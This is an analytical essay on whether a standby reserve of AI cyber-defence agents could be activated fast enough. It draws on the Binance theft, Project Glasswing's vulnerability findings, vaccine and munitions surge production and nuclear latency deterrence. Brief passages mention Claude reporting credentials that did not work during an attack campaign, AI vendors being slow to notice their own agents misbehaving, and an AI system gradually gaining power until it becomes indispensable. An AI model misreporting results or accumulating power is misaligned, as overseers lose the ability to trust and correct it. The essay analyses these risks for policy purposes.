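The campaign got into only a handful of its targets, and Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Defenders should not rely on attackers still having that problem with the much more capable models of late 2026.

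### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency worth $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*). They emptied the wallets in about four minutes, after months of preparation. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives Binance's own timeline, which has four possible starting points for timing the attack.

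| Possible first sign | Time until the theft | Would a ten-day reserve have been ready? |
|---|---|---|
| June: an engineer installs a malicious copy of a common tool | Four to five months | Yes |
| September: a second engineer downloads a fake job "assignment" onto a work computer | Four to eight weeks | Yes |
| 20 October: the intruders use an internal AI tool to reach two more employees' machines | Nine days | No, by about a day |
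| 29 October, 17:15: the intruders log on to one of those machines to launch the attack | Under three hours | No |

Binance noticed the problem in June. It replaced the computer and changed the credentials, a sensible response to what looked like a minor infection. But the hackers had already learned which employees worked on the wallets. The September download was harder to spot because the malware was new and got past the security software on the engineer's computer.

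The June infection turned out to be the start of a very large theft, but at the time it was one incident among many, and few managers would have activated a powerful reserve because of it. To have months to respond rather than hours, the defender would have to treat every early sign as serious instead of waiting until the attack is obvious.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing shows what can happen after activation. Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, on 7 April 2026, the company gave access to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic offered them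 up to $100 million in usage credits.

This was an early, limited deployment, the opposite of holding a system in reserve. The model searched code largely by itself, and people decided what to do about the results. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

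Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 of these to the maintainers of open-source software, and 75 of those had patches. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow its reports. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It named checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck.

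By autumn the gap between discovery and repair had grown. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public ledger of the open-source findings, which gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
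| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review, so the stages do not form a simple sequence. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "confirmed" findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Even so, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the bugs Anthropic had reported to them, or at most about three a day since April. At that pace, the other 4,458 would take four more years, although many of the reports were recent and the pace may improve.

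Critics think the record is worse than this. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September, while findings grew by nearly 12,000 in the same period. It also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of how few flaws had patches by June, and objected that Anthropic would not release details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

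In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) explains most of the disagreement over how many flaws have been patched. VulnCheck counted only the entries labeled "fixed" in the ledger, whereas Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft fix in their own products, so the ledger probably understates how much Glasswing has achieved. The ledger is still good evidence about open-source software, on which much of the internet depends.

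Owners who could change their own code fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, and business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. The delay came largely from the number of people who had to check a report, write a fix and agree to it. After a patch is released, every user still has to install it.

AI can write patches too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws, and found the patches often unreliable. Each model seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Six hard cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but for now a defender would need skilled engineers to check the patches.

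If a reserve's job is to repair software, T(effect) can therefore be much longer than T(activate). Replacing the four days in the worked example with the two weeks that an average patch took raises the total from 10 days to 20, not counting the time to install the patch. Garrity cites US government guidance that agencies should patch the most dangerous flaws within three days, but attackers may need less than two days to exploit them.

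Agents that hunt for intruders could take effect sooner than agents that search for flaws. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account. A government might reasonably hold a reserve for that kind of work until an emergency, but the search for flaws has to start months earlier for the repairs to be in place. If the government left its best flaw-finding model unused until an attack, it would get a long list of problems when its engineers had the least time to fix them.

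### Chips on standby

Activated agents also need computers to run on. A rough count of how many agents a set of chips can support is

Agents = (chips × tokens a chip can write per second × share of its time spent writing) ÷ tokens an agent writes per second

Suppose a chip can write 500 tokens a second in total for the agents it serves, but spends half its time reading logs and code. If a working agent writes 50 tokens a second, each chip can run five agents (500 × 0.5 ÷ 50), and 1,000 chips can run 5,000. These are round assumptions, and the true number of agents per chip could be several times higher or lower depending on the chip and the size of the model. If 2,000 banks, hospitals and utilities needed 50 agents each, the country would need 100,000 agents and 20,000 chips.

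The cost can be estimated from the price of Mythos Preview, which was to be $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written once partners had used their free credits. An agent writing 50 tokens a second nonstop would write 4.32 million a day, costing $540. If it read ten tokens for each one it wrote, the reading would add $1,080, for a total of $1,620 a day. At these prices, Anthropic's $100 million would run 5,000 agents for about twelve days, or 100,000 agents for about fifteen hours.

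The owner could rent out the chips in peacetime on condition that it could take them back, but T(activate) would then include the time needed to clear other people's work off them. The owner would also have to expect attackers to target the data centre first. Agents that run on a commercial cloud are no use if the attack has disabled the cloud or the connection between it and the power station.

### Faster and slower threats

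A state might want a reserve against other dangers besides cyberattacks. The estimates below are rough judgements of how well a ten-day reserve would work against four kinds of threat.

| Threat | Time from first sign to lasting damage | Main delay for the defender | Value of a ten-day reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Minutes to months | Noticing, if the attackers are patient; every step, if they are quick | Good only against slow campaigns |
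| Drone swarm | Minutes after launch, or weeks if someone sees the preparations | Getting interceptors into place | Very little without warning before launch |
| Engineered disease | Days to months | Testing, making and distributing medicines | Some, for research and planning |
| Slow accumulation of power | Months to years | Agreeing that there is an emergency | Plenty of time, but perhaps no decision |

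A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in six minutes. Software agents could help aim a defender's guns and jammers in that time, but they could not build or move any. This is why navies install guns like Phalanx in advance.

A disease spreads more slowly. Covid-19 took about ten weeks to go from the first public reports to the World Health Organization calling it a pandemic. An engineered disease could spread faster, or its makers could release it in many cities at once, but agents would probably still have useful work to do after ten days of preparation. They might design a treatment quickly, but getting it to patients would take far longer, so T(effect) would again be the largest term.

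The condition is hardest to apply when power accumulates slowly. An AI system, or the company running it, might gradually become indispensable to a country's banks, ministries and army. The country may have years to act, but every step looks harmless, many people profit from it, and nobody can point to a day when the attack began. T(decide) could then last until the damage is beyond repair, however quickly engineers could activate the reserve.

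### Buying time

A supporter of the reserve could reply that ordinary tools can hold off an attack during activation. Some of the best protections need no agents. Anthropic's May update recommends safer default settings, thorough logs and multi-factor authentication, because these work even when a patch is late. Kutscher recommends keeping backups separate from the main network and in a form that nobody can alter. Backups lengthen T(damage), because damage that the victim can repair doesn't count as irreversible.

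This works better against sabotage than against theft, because a backup can't make stolen information secret again. Attackers also adapt to the defences. Ransomware groups now destroy backups, and callers persuade help-desk staff to let them past the second identity check. For the ten-day reserve to be ready before the six-hour intrusion is complete, the tools would have to slow the intruders down by a factor of forty. Even a tenfold delay, which would be a great success, would give the defender only two and a half days. And if bounded tools could reliably hold off hostile agents for ten days, the defender would have less need of the reserve.

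Early warning may help more, because it lets defenders start activating the reserve sooner. Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as signs of a serious intrusion to come, because hand-offs between criminal groups now take seconds. Companies that sell access to AI models can sometimes warn many victims at once, as Anthropic did in 2025. But they can do this only while the attackers are using their models, and they may be slow to notice even their own agents misbehaving, as they were in the incidents of 2026.

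Weak signs are also common. Binance said it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026 by early November, or about one every five days. A company that activated a ten-day reserve for each of them would have had its agents running or starting up almost all year, even without counting false alarms.

After a weak sign, it would be more practical for the defender to begin only the low-risk steps. It could free up chips, update its map of the network and call in the officials who can give permission, while keeping the agents off. If this preparation cut T(activate) from three days to one, the ten days in the example would become eight. Had the company noticed the Binance thieves within two days of the intrusion on 20 October, the eight days would have ended a day before the theft.

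## What vaccine and munitions production show about surge capacity

Nobody knows how long an AI reserve would take to activate, because no government has had to activate one. But governments have often relied on standby capacity for vaccines and weapons, with mixed results. In 2020 a company designed a working Covid-19 vaccine in two days, but during the same pandemic a plant that the US government had reserved for making vaccines spoiled hundreds of millions of doses.

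### A vaccine designed in two days

The fastest Covid-19 vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells that receive the vaccine make a piece of the virus, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To target a new virus, a developer changes the instructions and keeps most of the manufacturing process. The American company Moderna had worked on this method for about ten years before the pandemic without getting a product approved.

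| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in China publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 January 2020 | – |
| Vaccine design settled | 13 January | 2 |
| First batch for trials finished | 7 February | 25 |
| First volunteer injected | 16 March | 38 |
| Final-stage trial begins | 27 July | 133 |
| US emergency authorisation | 18 December | 144 |
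| US government has received 100 million doses | Late March 2021 | About 100 |

Pfizer and BioNTech used the same method and were slightly faster. Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the sequence came out.

Having a platform ready did the most to shorten the first 27 days. Government scientists had already learned from MERS, a related virus, how to hold the spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. Moderna had a plant making small batches of other experimental medicines and had been planning a rehearsal with the government using a different virus, Nipah.

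The platform helped much less with the trials and the review, which took 277 of the 342 days to authorisation. About 30,000 people joined Moderna's final trial, and the company then had to wait for enough of them to catch Covid-19. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data. These stages went faster than usual mainly because governments paid companies to overlap them and to start production before the results were in. Supply took even longer, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

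The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments backed in 2021, aims to speed up the slow stages so that a vaccine is ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, leads the work on vaccines. Moderna needed 65 days to reach its first volunteer. That pace would leave 35 days for the remaining steps, which took 277 days in 2020. CEPI therefore wants researchers to develop and test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, so that they have less to prove about the final version. It also wants trial sites, regulators and factories to be ready beforehand. The holder of an AI reserve could similarly test a family of agents in peacetime, then check only what differs in the version it deploys in an emergency.

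Less than five years after mRNA vaccines proved successful, the US health department, their largest public backer, had withdrawn much of its funding for the next emergency. In May 2025 it cancelled more than $700 million in support for Moderna's pandemic flu vaccine, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a claim many scientists disputed.

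### The plant in Baltimore

The United States had also paid for standby factory space. In 2012 the health department hired Emergent BioSolutions to equip its Bayview plant in Baltimore for making vaccines in a pandemic. In May 2020 the company won a $628 million contract to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. The contract obliged Emergent to keep its reserved capacity "in a state of readiness", according to *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

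The plant was not ready, and officials had reason to know it. Government auditors had found failing quality systems there in April 2020, before the award, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found that the company did not train employees for their particular jobs. That June, Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement", and said he had been warning senior executives for a few years. That summer, the company acknowledged that most of its temporary staff had little or no pharmaceutical experience.

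Emergent began commercial production in late July before it had fixed all the problems. It lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbes in October and November, and AstraZeneca concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame. In March 2021 Emergent found that it had cross-contaminated the two companies' vaccines. The government stopped production for three months, but many of the doses the plant made afterwards were also unusable.

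House investigators first counted nearly 400 million wasted vaccine doses at Emergent BioSolutions. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) raised the total to 525 million. The FDA released more than 180 million usable doses that the plant had made before the shutdown. The government had paid Emergent $330 million when it ended the contract in November 2021.

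The investigation was done for two Democratic committee chairs and criticises the Trump administration for awarding the contract, but two customers, an outside consultant and the FDA had all independently found serious faults. Emergent had the building and the equipment, but too few people who had made vaccines on this scale. Pfizer, by contrast, made much of its vaccine in plants it already ran.

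The inspections came too late to be much use. With thousands of people dying every week, officials probably felt they couldn't reject a large plant over its poor quality systems. A government that discovered a fault in its stored AI agents on the first day of an attack would face the same pressure to use them anyway.

### Artillery shells

Arms makers distinguish warm production lines from cold ones. A warm line keeps running, often well below full speed, so that workers stay practised and suppliers stay in business. A cold line has stopped, and restarting it may mean finding new workers and new parts.

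The American production line for 155 mm shells, the army's standard artillery round, was already running when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It was making about 14,000 shells a month, and the army set out to raise that to 100,000 by October 2025. Minadeo (2025) reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* that monthly output reached 40,000 in 2024 and then stayed there for nearly a year. By March 2026 it had fallen to 36,000, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report described in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). The army had spent $4.5 billion on production by September 2025, Vandiver (2026) reported.

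Most of the shortfall was in the metal bodies of the shells:

| Plant making shell bodies | Monthly goal | Monthly output, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |

The plants were making about 46,000 shell bodies a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells. The plants that fill and pack the shells may therefore have been limiting output too, and they had also missed their goal.

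The Mesquite plant cost the army $469 million. The inspector general, quoted in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026), explained that the contractor, General Dynamics, proposed adapting equipment designed for an older shell. The army agreed because the equipment was available and adapting it seemed quicker than ordering new machines. Officials knew the process was unproven. The plant opened in May 2024, and almost two years later it had not made a single shell body that met the specifications.

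Under the army's current plan, the Mesquite plant would make 20,000 shell bodies a month, and new suppliers would make another 9,000 by December 2028. If the other three plants also met their goals, the total would reach 100,000 a month, about three years late. Altman reports that donations to Ukraine, training and foreign sales had used up more than 3.6 million shells since the war began. Replacing them at 36,000 a month would take over eight years.

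### Restarting the Stinger

Ukraine used the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, heavily from the first days of the war. The United States had not bought any for 18 years. It had sensible reasons not to buy more, because it had full stocks, was refurbishing old missiles to extend their lives, and was planning a replacement.

Lack of money did not delay the Stinger missiles ordered in 2022. The Pentagon placed an order within 20 days of receiving emergency funds (Loidolt, 2025, *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*), buying 1,300 missiles for $624.6 million (Selinger, *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says*). Raytheon, the manufacturer, first expected to reach the necessary output in 2023 or 2024 (Breaking Defense, 2022). The Pentagon and Raytheon later estimated that the first deliveries would come no earlier than mid-2026 (Loidolt, 2025).

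When Raytheon restarted Stinger missile production, engineers had to redesign some electronics that were no longer on the market. Workers assemble the missile by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023) describes retired employees in their seventies teaching new ones, and test equipment covered in spider webs coming out of warehouses. Automating the work would have meant redesigning the missile and certifying it again. Raytheon had previously restarted the line seven times for foreign buyers, but those buyers had supplied many of the rare parts themselves.

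Loidolt compared the Stinger with three other missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine:

| Missile | Buying before the 2022 invasion | Growth in production, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor for Patriot air defences | US Army bought over 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | Over 100 percent |
| GMLRS, a guided rocket | US Army and foreign partners bought over 26,000 from 2017 to 2021 | 40 percent |
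| Javelin, an anti-tank missile | Line only minimally active | 14 percent |
| Stinger | No US orders for 18 years | No surge |

The Pentagon found money and signed contracts quickly for all four. Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the crisis made the difference, because regular buying had exposed shortages early enough to fix them. For instance, the GMLRS programme had stocked up on a chip that was going out of production and had begun preparing a second supplier of rocket motors.

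Four missiles are a small sample, and Loidolt notes that they are not perfectly comparable. The Patriot figure also makes the surge look more effective than it was, since the manufacturer had planned to expand before the invasion and had started enlarging its factory in 2019. The Stinger and Javelin cases are more convincing because the government tried to spend its way out of both shortages and the factories could not raise production in response.

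The Pentagon had evidence from a 1982 exercise called Proud Saber that six months of emergency effort would yield "only a negligible increase in production", because equipment was scarce, some parts were slow to make and the military relied on single suppliers. Identifying these problems did not fix them, and they were still holding up production forty years later.

*The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* (Loidolt, 2026) recommends keeping selected production lines warm, writing a surge plan for each munition and practising it. Funding has been too erratic for that. *Stinger Mods*, HigherGov's compilation of budget data, puts the army's main Stinger budget line at zero in 2021, $304 million in 2022 and $275,000 in 2023. The army requested $506 million for 2026. *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that in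 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was still warning that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking production and funding to its needs.

Foreign customers can keep a production line running when domestic orders stop. Raytheon (2026) announced in July that it was working with European companies to double production of the Stinger missile. In *Sustaining the Stinger* (2026), Forecast International expects foreign demand to keep the line open well after the missile's American successor enters production, which is due by 2028.

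### Skills that nobody wrote down

Ford examined what it would take for the United States to give up its nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. He drew on interviews at the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories and on the experience of the American weapons complex after the Cold War. The practical problems he identified include retaining knowledge, relearning what people have forgotten, and keeping the whole programme from deteriorating over time.

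A well-known example of lost knowledge is Fogbank, a secret material in the warheads of American submarine missiles. The government made it until the 1980s and needed more when it began refurbishing the warheads in the 2000s. The GAO reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, and the refurbishment fell at least a year behind.

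Engineers at Los Alamos eventually worked out that the original material had depended on an impurity in one of its ingredients, which modern purification removed. Better records would not have been enough, because the earlier workers had not known that the impurity mattered. The developer of a stored AI agent could save every file and still lose something whose importance no one had recognized, such as an operator's habit of checking one unreliable sensor before trusting the agent's reports.

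Ford also asks how large the rebuilt arsenal and its factories should be. Planners would have to guess what the weapons would be for in a world that had abolished them, then add spare capacity in case an enemy destroyed some of the plants. Too small a reserve would be inadequate, but a larger one would cost more every year and be a tempting target for budget cuts. The owner of an AI reserve faces the same choice about how many chips and staff to keep. An estimate of 50 agents for each hospital would be far too low if the attack required 500.

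### Stepnogorsk

Standby capacity can also be dangerous when it works. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to mass-produce anthrax if war broke out, even though it had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned this. Stepnogorsk took over much of the role of a military plant in Sverdlovsk, where an accident in 1979 had released anthrax and killed at least 66 people.

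Ken Alibek, who ran the plant before emigrating to the United States, said a civilian enterprise served as its cover. On orders from Moscow, which never came, the staff were to start up a row of 20,000-litre fermenters and produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in about 220 days.

To be ready to start on command, Stepnogorsk needed live cultures, trained staff and trial runs, so the preparations were hazardous long before any mobilisation. The danger also outlasted the Soviet Union, whose collapse left the plant in a newly independent country with little money to guard or convert it. The United States paid to dismantle it.

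A reserve of AI agents could outlive its owner in the same way. If a company that stored a powerful agent went bankrupt, the weights would still exist, and somebody would have to decide who got them. An agent built for defence might also contain detailed knowledge of how to break into networks, which a new owner could use for attack.

### What an AI owner can and cannot copy

The owner of an AI reserve can copy a finished agent at once, which is one large advantage over these factories. If a defender needed only software, Stinger production would be a poor guide to how fast a reserve could grow.

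But the number of agents that can do useful work depends on whatever is scarcest:

Agents at work = the smallest of (copies of the agent, agents the chips can run, agents the staff can supervise, agents the networks are ready to admit)

A country might want 100,000 agents to protect 2,000 organisations, such as banks and hospitals, with 50 agents in each. It could have unlimited copies of the agents, enough chips to run all 100,000, and 1,000 trained operators who can each supervise 40 agents, or 40,000 altogether. But if only 200 of the organisations had tested their connection to the agents and agreed on what the agents may do, only 10,000 agents could start work. More chips would not raise that number, because the other organisations would still have to make the same preparations.

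CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* puts the manufacturing lead time for advanced missiles at 25 to 51 months. Chips also have a long supply chain, so a government that had not reserved enough of them could not order a new data centre for next week. It could, however, take over chips that businesses already use, whereas there is no civilian stock of Patriot interceptors.

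Running more copies of an agent speeds up some tests but not others. The 30,000 ten-hour runs needed to look for rare failures could finish in ten hours if 30,000 copies ran at once. Moderna couldn't shorten its trial this way because it had to wait for volunteers to fall ill. But more copies don't speed up a trial on a live network that has to include a month-end payroll or a winter peak in electricity demand.

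The commercial parts of the reserve, such as chips and general-purpose models, should survive budget cuts because businesses pay for them. Nobody outside the government has much reason to pay for a sealed replica of the electricity grid, or for a yearly drill in which officials practise authorising an agent to act. These parts are the hardest to improvise and the most likely to lose their funding in a decade without a crisis.

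Keeping an AI reserve warm is riskier than keeping a missile line warm. A Patriot factory that runs slowly just adds interceptors to a warehouse, but keeping AI agents warm means running them, which creates the hazards that storage was supposed to avoid. The holder can reduce the risk by testing the parts separately. Data centres could practise clearing their chips, and network engineers could test connections with a tool that can only read data. Europe's proposed surge capacity for AI relies on similar peacetime practice.

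Operators could train on an older, weaker agent that the holder understands well. This would teach them the procedures, but perhaps not how a new agent behaves. Similarly, General Dynamics had been making shell bodies at Scranton for twenty years when the army chose it for Mesquite, but the equipment there was unfamiliar.

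## Whether the ability to build a weapon deters attack

A reserve that is slow to activate could still protect its owner if the prospect of activation deterred attacks. Countries that could build nuclear weapons but have not done so have tried this for decades. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing plant, but no bomb. Political scientists disagree about whether such threats work, and the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are a difficult case in that debate.

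### Deterrence without a weapon

Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three ways a country without nuclear weapons can use its ability to build them.

In deterrence by proliferation, a country threatens to build nuclear weapons, but not necessarily to use them. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said in 1961 that Egypt would get atomic weapons "at any costs" if Israel built them. Such a threat can deter somewhat because a nuclear-armed rival is harder to invade and might launch a weapon by accident. But facing a newly armed rival is a mild punishment compared with a nuclear strike.

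In deterrence by delayed attack, a country threatens to build a bomb after a war starts and then use it. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president of Iran, implied such a threat in 2005 when he said that attacking Iran would be "foolhardy" once the country had mastered producing nuclear fuel.

Deterrence by doubt depends on a rival being unable to tell whether a country already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might have one. Iraq had started a crash programme and hoped to finish a weapon by April. The doubt did not deter the American-led coalition, which attacked in February and freed Kuwait in four days.

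Fuhrmann identifies three obstacles. The most obvious is delay. A leader may not think far enough ahead to see the punishment coming, may expect to win the war or destroy the nuclear plants first, or may care little about costs that fall on a successor. The last two effects can be put into a simple formula, which is not Fuhrmann's:

Force of the threat = C × s^t × d^t

Delay weakens a threat of punishment because the defender may lose the ability to punish and the attacker gives less weight to later costs. If that ability has a 70 percent chance of surviving each year, and the attacker gives a cost one year away 80 percent of the weight of an immediate one, a threat delayed by five years keeps less than 6 percent of its force, but one delayed by a month keeps 95 percent.

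Rivals will also not believe a threat to build a bomb over a small matter, because building one is expensive and may bring sanctions, and a country can carry out the threat only once. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, for instance, nobody had reason to expect Japan to build a bomb in response.

The threat can also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, or start an arms race. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants.

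Fuhrmann thinks a country can reduce these problems if it meets three conditions:

- A short path to the bomb. The country needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant that its rivals know about. This cuts the delay and shows that the country is serious. Countries with such plants also tend to have many nuclear sites, which are harder to destroy. One Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his garden.
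- High stakes. A threat to the country's survival makes it believable that the country would accept the costs of arming.
- Visible restraint. Rivals have to believe that the country will not build the bomb if they leave it alone. Otherwise they will face the punishment whatever they do, and have no reason to hold back.

Restraint is essential only for deterrence by proliferation. It makes deterrence by doubt harder, because a reassured rival will not suspect a hidden bomb. Even if a country meets all three conditions, Fuhrmann expects the benefits to be small and unreliable.

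### What the statistics show

To test the theory, Fuhrmann studied pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010. He used their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were, and looked at what happened after one of them gained the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. He matched and weighted the pairs to compare similar cases, and separated countries racing to build a bomb from those that were not.

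| Outcome | With restraint | Without restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the rivals' UN votes | Rose by 8 to 12 percent, for at least six years | Fell by 10 to 32 percent |
| International crises | Fewer | Much less reliable deterrence |
| Preventive attacks | Weaker incentive to attack | Significant risk |
| Nuclear weapons programmes in rival countries | Less likely | Arms races |

UN votes are indirect evidence about deterrence. Two rivals might vote more alike because one has become cautious, or because relations were improving for another reason. The number of crises is a better measure. In *Reaping Rewards*, Fuhrmann (2024) also tested the effect on fatal military disputes, which are even closer to the attacks a defender wants to prevent. But he does not list fewer fatal disputes among the benefits in his talk or in a later article on the findings.

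*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) concludes that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". It found no significant relationship between having enrichment or reprocessing plants and being the target of a military dispute. But states with such plants were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A country could have fewer crises with its neighbours and still face more sanctions from the United States, which has long tried to stop the spread of these plants. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, because in 2015 Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach also studied military disputes and found that latent states were less likely to be targets.

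The studies also counted different countries. Fuhrmann and Tkach identified 31 that had been latent at some time. Malandra's slides, *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency by Mehta and Whitlark*, describe a narrower count of 22 states with at least a pilot-scale plant. Fuhrmann expects larger plants to deter more than laboratory equipment, so the narrower count should have made a deterrent effect easier to find. But according to the slides, that study recorded only whether a state had a dispute in a given year, so it would have missed the effect of a threat that cut the number of disputes from five to one.

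The most important difference is probably that Mehta and Whitlark did not separate restrained programmes from unrestrained ones. If latency helps one group and harms the other, the average over both can be near zero. The midpoints of Fuhrmann's UN voting results are a 10 percent gain for restrained programmes and a 21 percent loss for unrestrained ones, which would cancel out if about two-thirds of the cases were restrained. Fuhrmann makes a similar criticism of the earlier studies, including his own with Tkach. He adds that those studies may not show cause and effect, since countries in danger may be more likely to seek latency.

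Fuhrmann's solution has its own weakness because it requires a judgement about which programmes were restrained. He classified them by what each country was doing, but his theory is about what its rivals believed it was doing, and he concedes that officials in the same government can disagree about that. He regards the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

### Iran

Iran is the most important recent test. By October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and a regional war began, Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) examines how Iran used that ability during the war.

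Iran's nuclear latency seems to have deterred the United States to some extent at first. Militias that Iran supported attacked American forces 19 times before the United States struck back, and more than 170 times by early February 2024. Washington also persuaded its European allies not to censure Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024. American and European officials said they feared that pressure would make Iran expand its nuclear programme. But Washington also had other reasons to avoid a wider war, so latency only partly explains its restraint.

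Iran's threats to build nuclear weapons did not deter Israel. Iranian officials began making them openly in April 2024, after Iran and Israel exchanged attacks. Israel's immediate response was limited, but by the end of October it had crippled Iran's ally Hezbollah and destroyed Iran's best air defences. Iranian officials made fewer nuclear threats as the danger grew, and Brewer infers that they now thought the threats would invite an attack. Iranian scientists were secretly doing research that would help them build a bomb.

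That research was a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed scientists and military leaders, and the United States then bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the two countries began a much larger campaign, in which they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire in April broke down in July, and the conflict was still unresolved in early December.

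The bombing did not destroy Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA last estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025, and can no longer establish how much there is or where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 42 kilograms of uranium at this enrichment, as enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. In November the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, which Iran declared the day before the bombing started and no inspector has seen (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran let inspectors back in (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium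 raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

One reading is that Iran's latency failed. Brewer says Iran arguably met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions, so its threats should have worked. Instead, Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast, he said he was confident that no country would want to copy Iran's approach.

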